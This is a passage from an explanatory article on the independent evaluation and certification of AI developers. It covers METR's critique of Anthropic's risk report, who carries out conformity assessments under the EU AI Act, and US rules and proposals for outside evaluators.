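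METR's record counters part of the criticism. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. An evaluator that approved whatever its host wrote would not have published that finding. METR also depends less on any one company than a small auditor would, because it raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026 (METR, *Updates*).

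The criticism about authority is harder to answer. When browser makers lose confidence in a certificate authority, they can put it out of business. METR can only publish, and Anthropic can end its access. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also dropped one planned check, on how it divides computing power between safety and other work, before METR had reached a conclusion.

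The assessment also concerns a company's overall rate of progress, so it isn't evidence of what a particular Claude agent did. To vouch for that agent's actions, METR would need the agent's records, and it would face the same questions about who wrote them.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act relies more on self-assessment than its reputation suggests. Before selling a "high-risk" system, the provider has to put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Who carries out the assessment depends on what the system is used for.

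| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| An agent that ranks job applicants or decides on credit | The provider itself |
| A system that identifies people by their faces | The provider, if it fully applies recognised EU standards; otherwise an outside body |
| AI that is a safety part of a regulated product, such as many medical devices | Usually the outside body that already approves the product |
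| An agent that deletes a company's own idle servers | Normally nobody, because this use isn't high-risk |

A national authority must first approve the outside body, called a notified body, which may not have a financial interest in the system it assesses. But the provider usually chooses the notified body and pays its fee, as the plants in Gujarat did. A certificate for one of the listed uses can last up to four years. That is a long time for software whose underlying model may change every few months, although a substantial change requires a new assessment.

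These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for regulated products.

Under separate rules in the Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them for serious risks. Developers who sign a voluntary 2025 code of practice also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

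American law requires less. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but not to hire any. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic and other companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge lets each company choose its evaluator and set the terms of access.

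Another California bill from 2025, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers receive some protection from lawsuits. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also make false certification more valuable. If the protection were worth $1 million to a developer, and a certifier could charge that full amount for a false certificate, then with a 2% chance of exposure it would take a bond of more than $50 million to deter the certifier.

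A notified body needs official approval, while METR can evaluate a model for Anthropic without a licence. There is also no agreed standard for the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet settled what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. A licence could exclude unqualified firms and require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. But it would mostly certify an evaluator's identity and procedures, and DigiNotar's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, would easily have obtained one. Random back-checks of evaluators' work, as in Gujarat, would test whether their findings were true.
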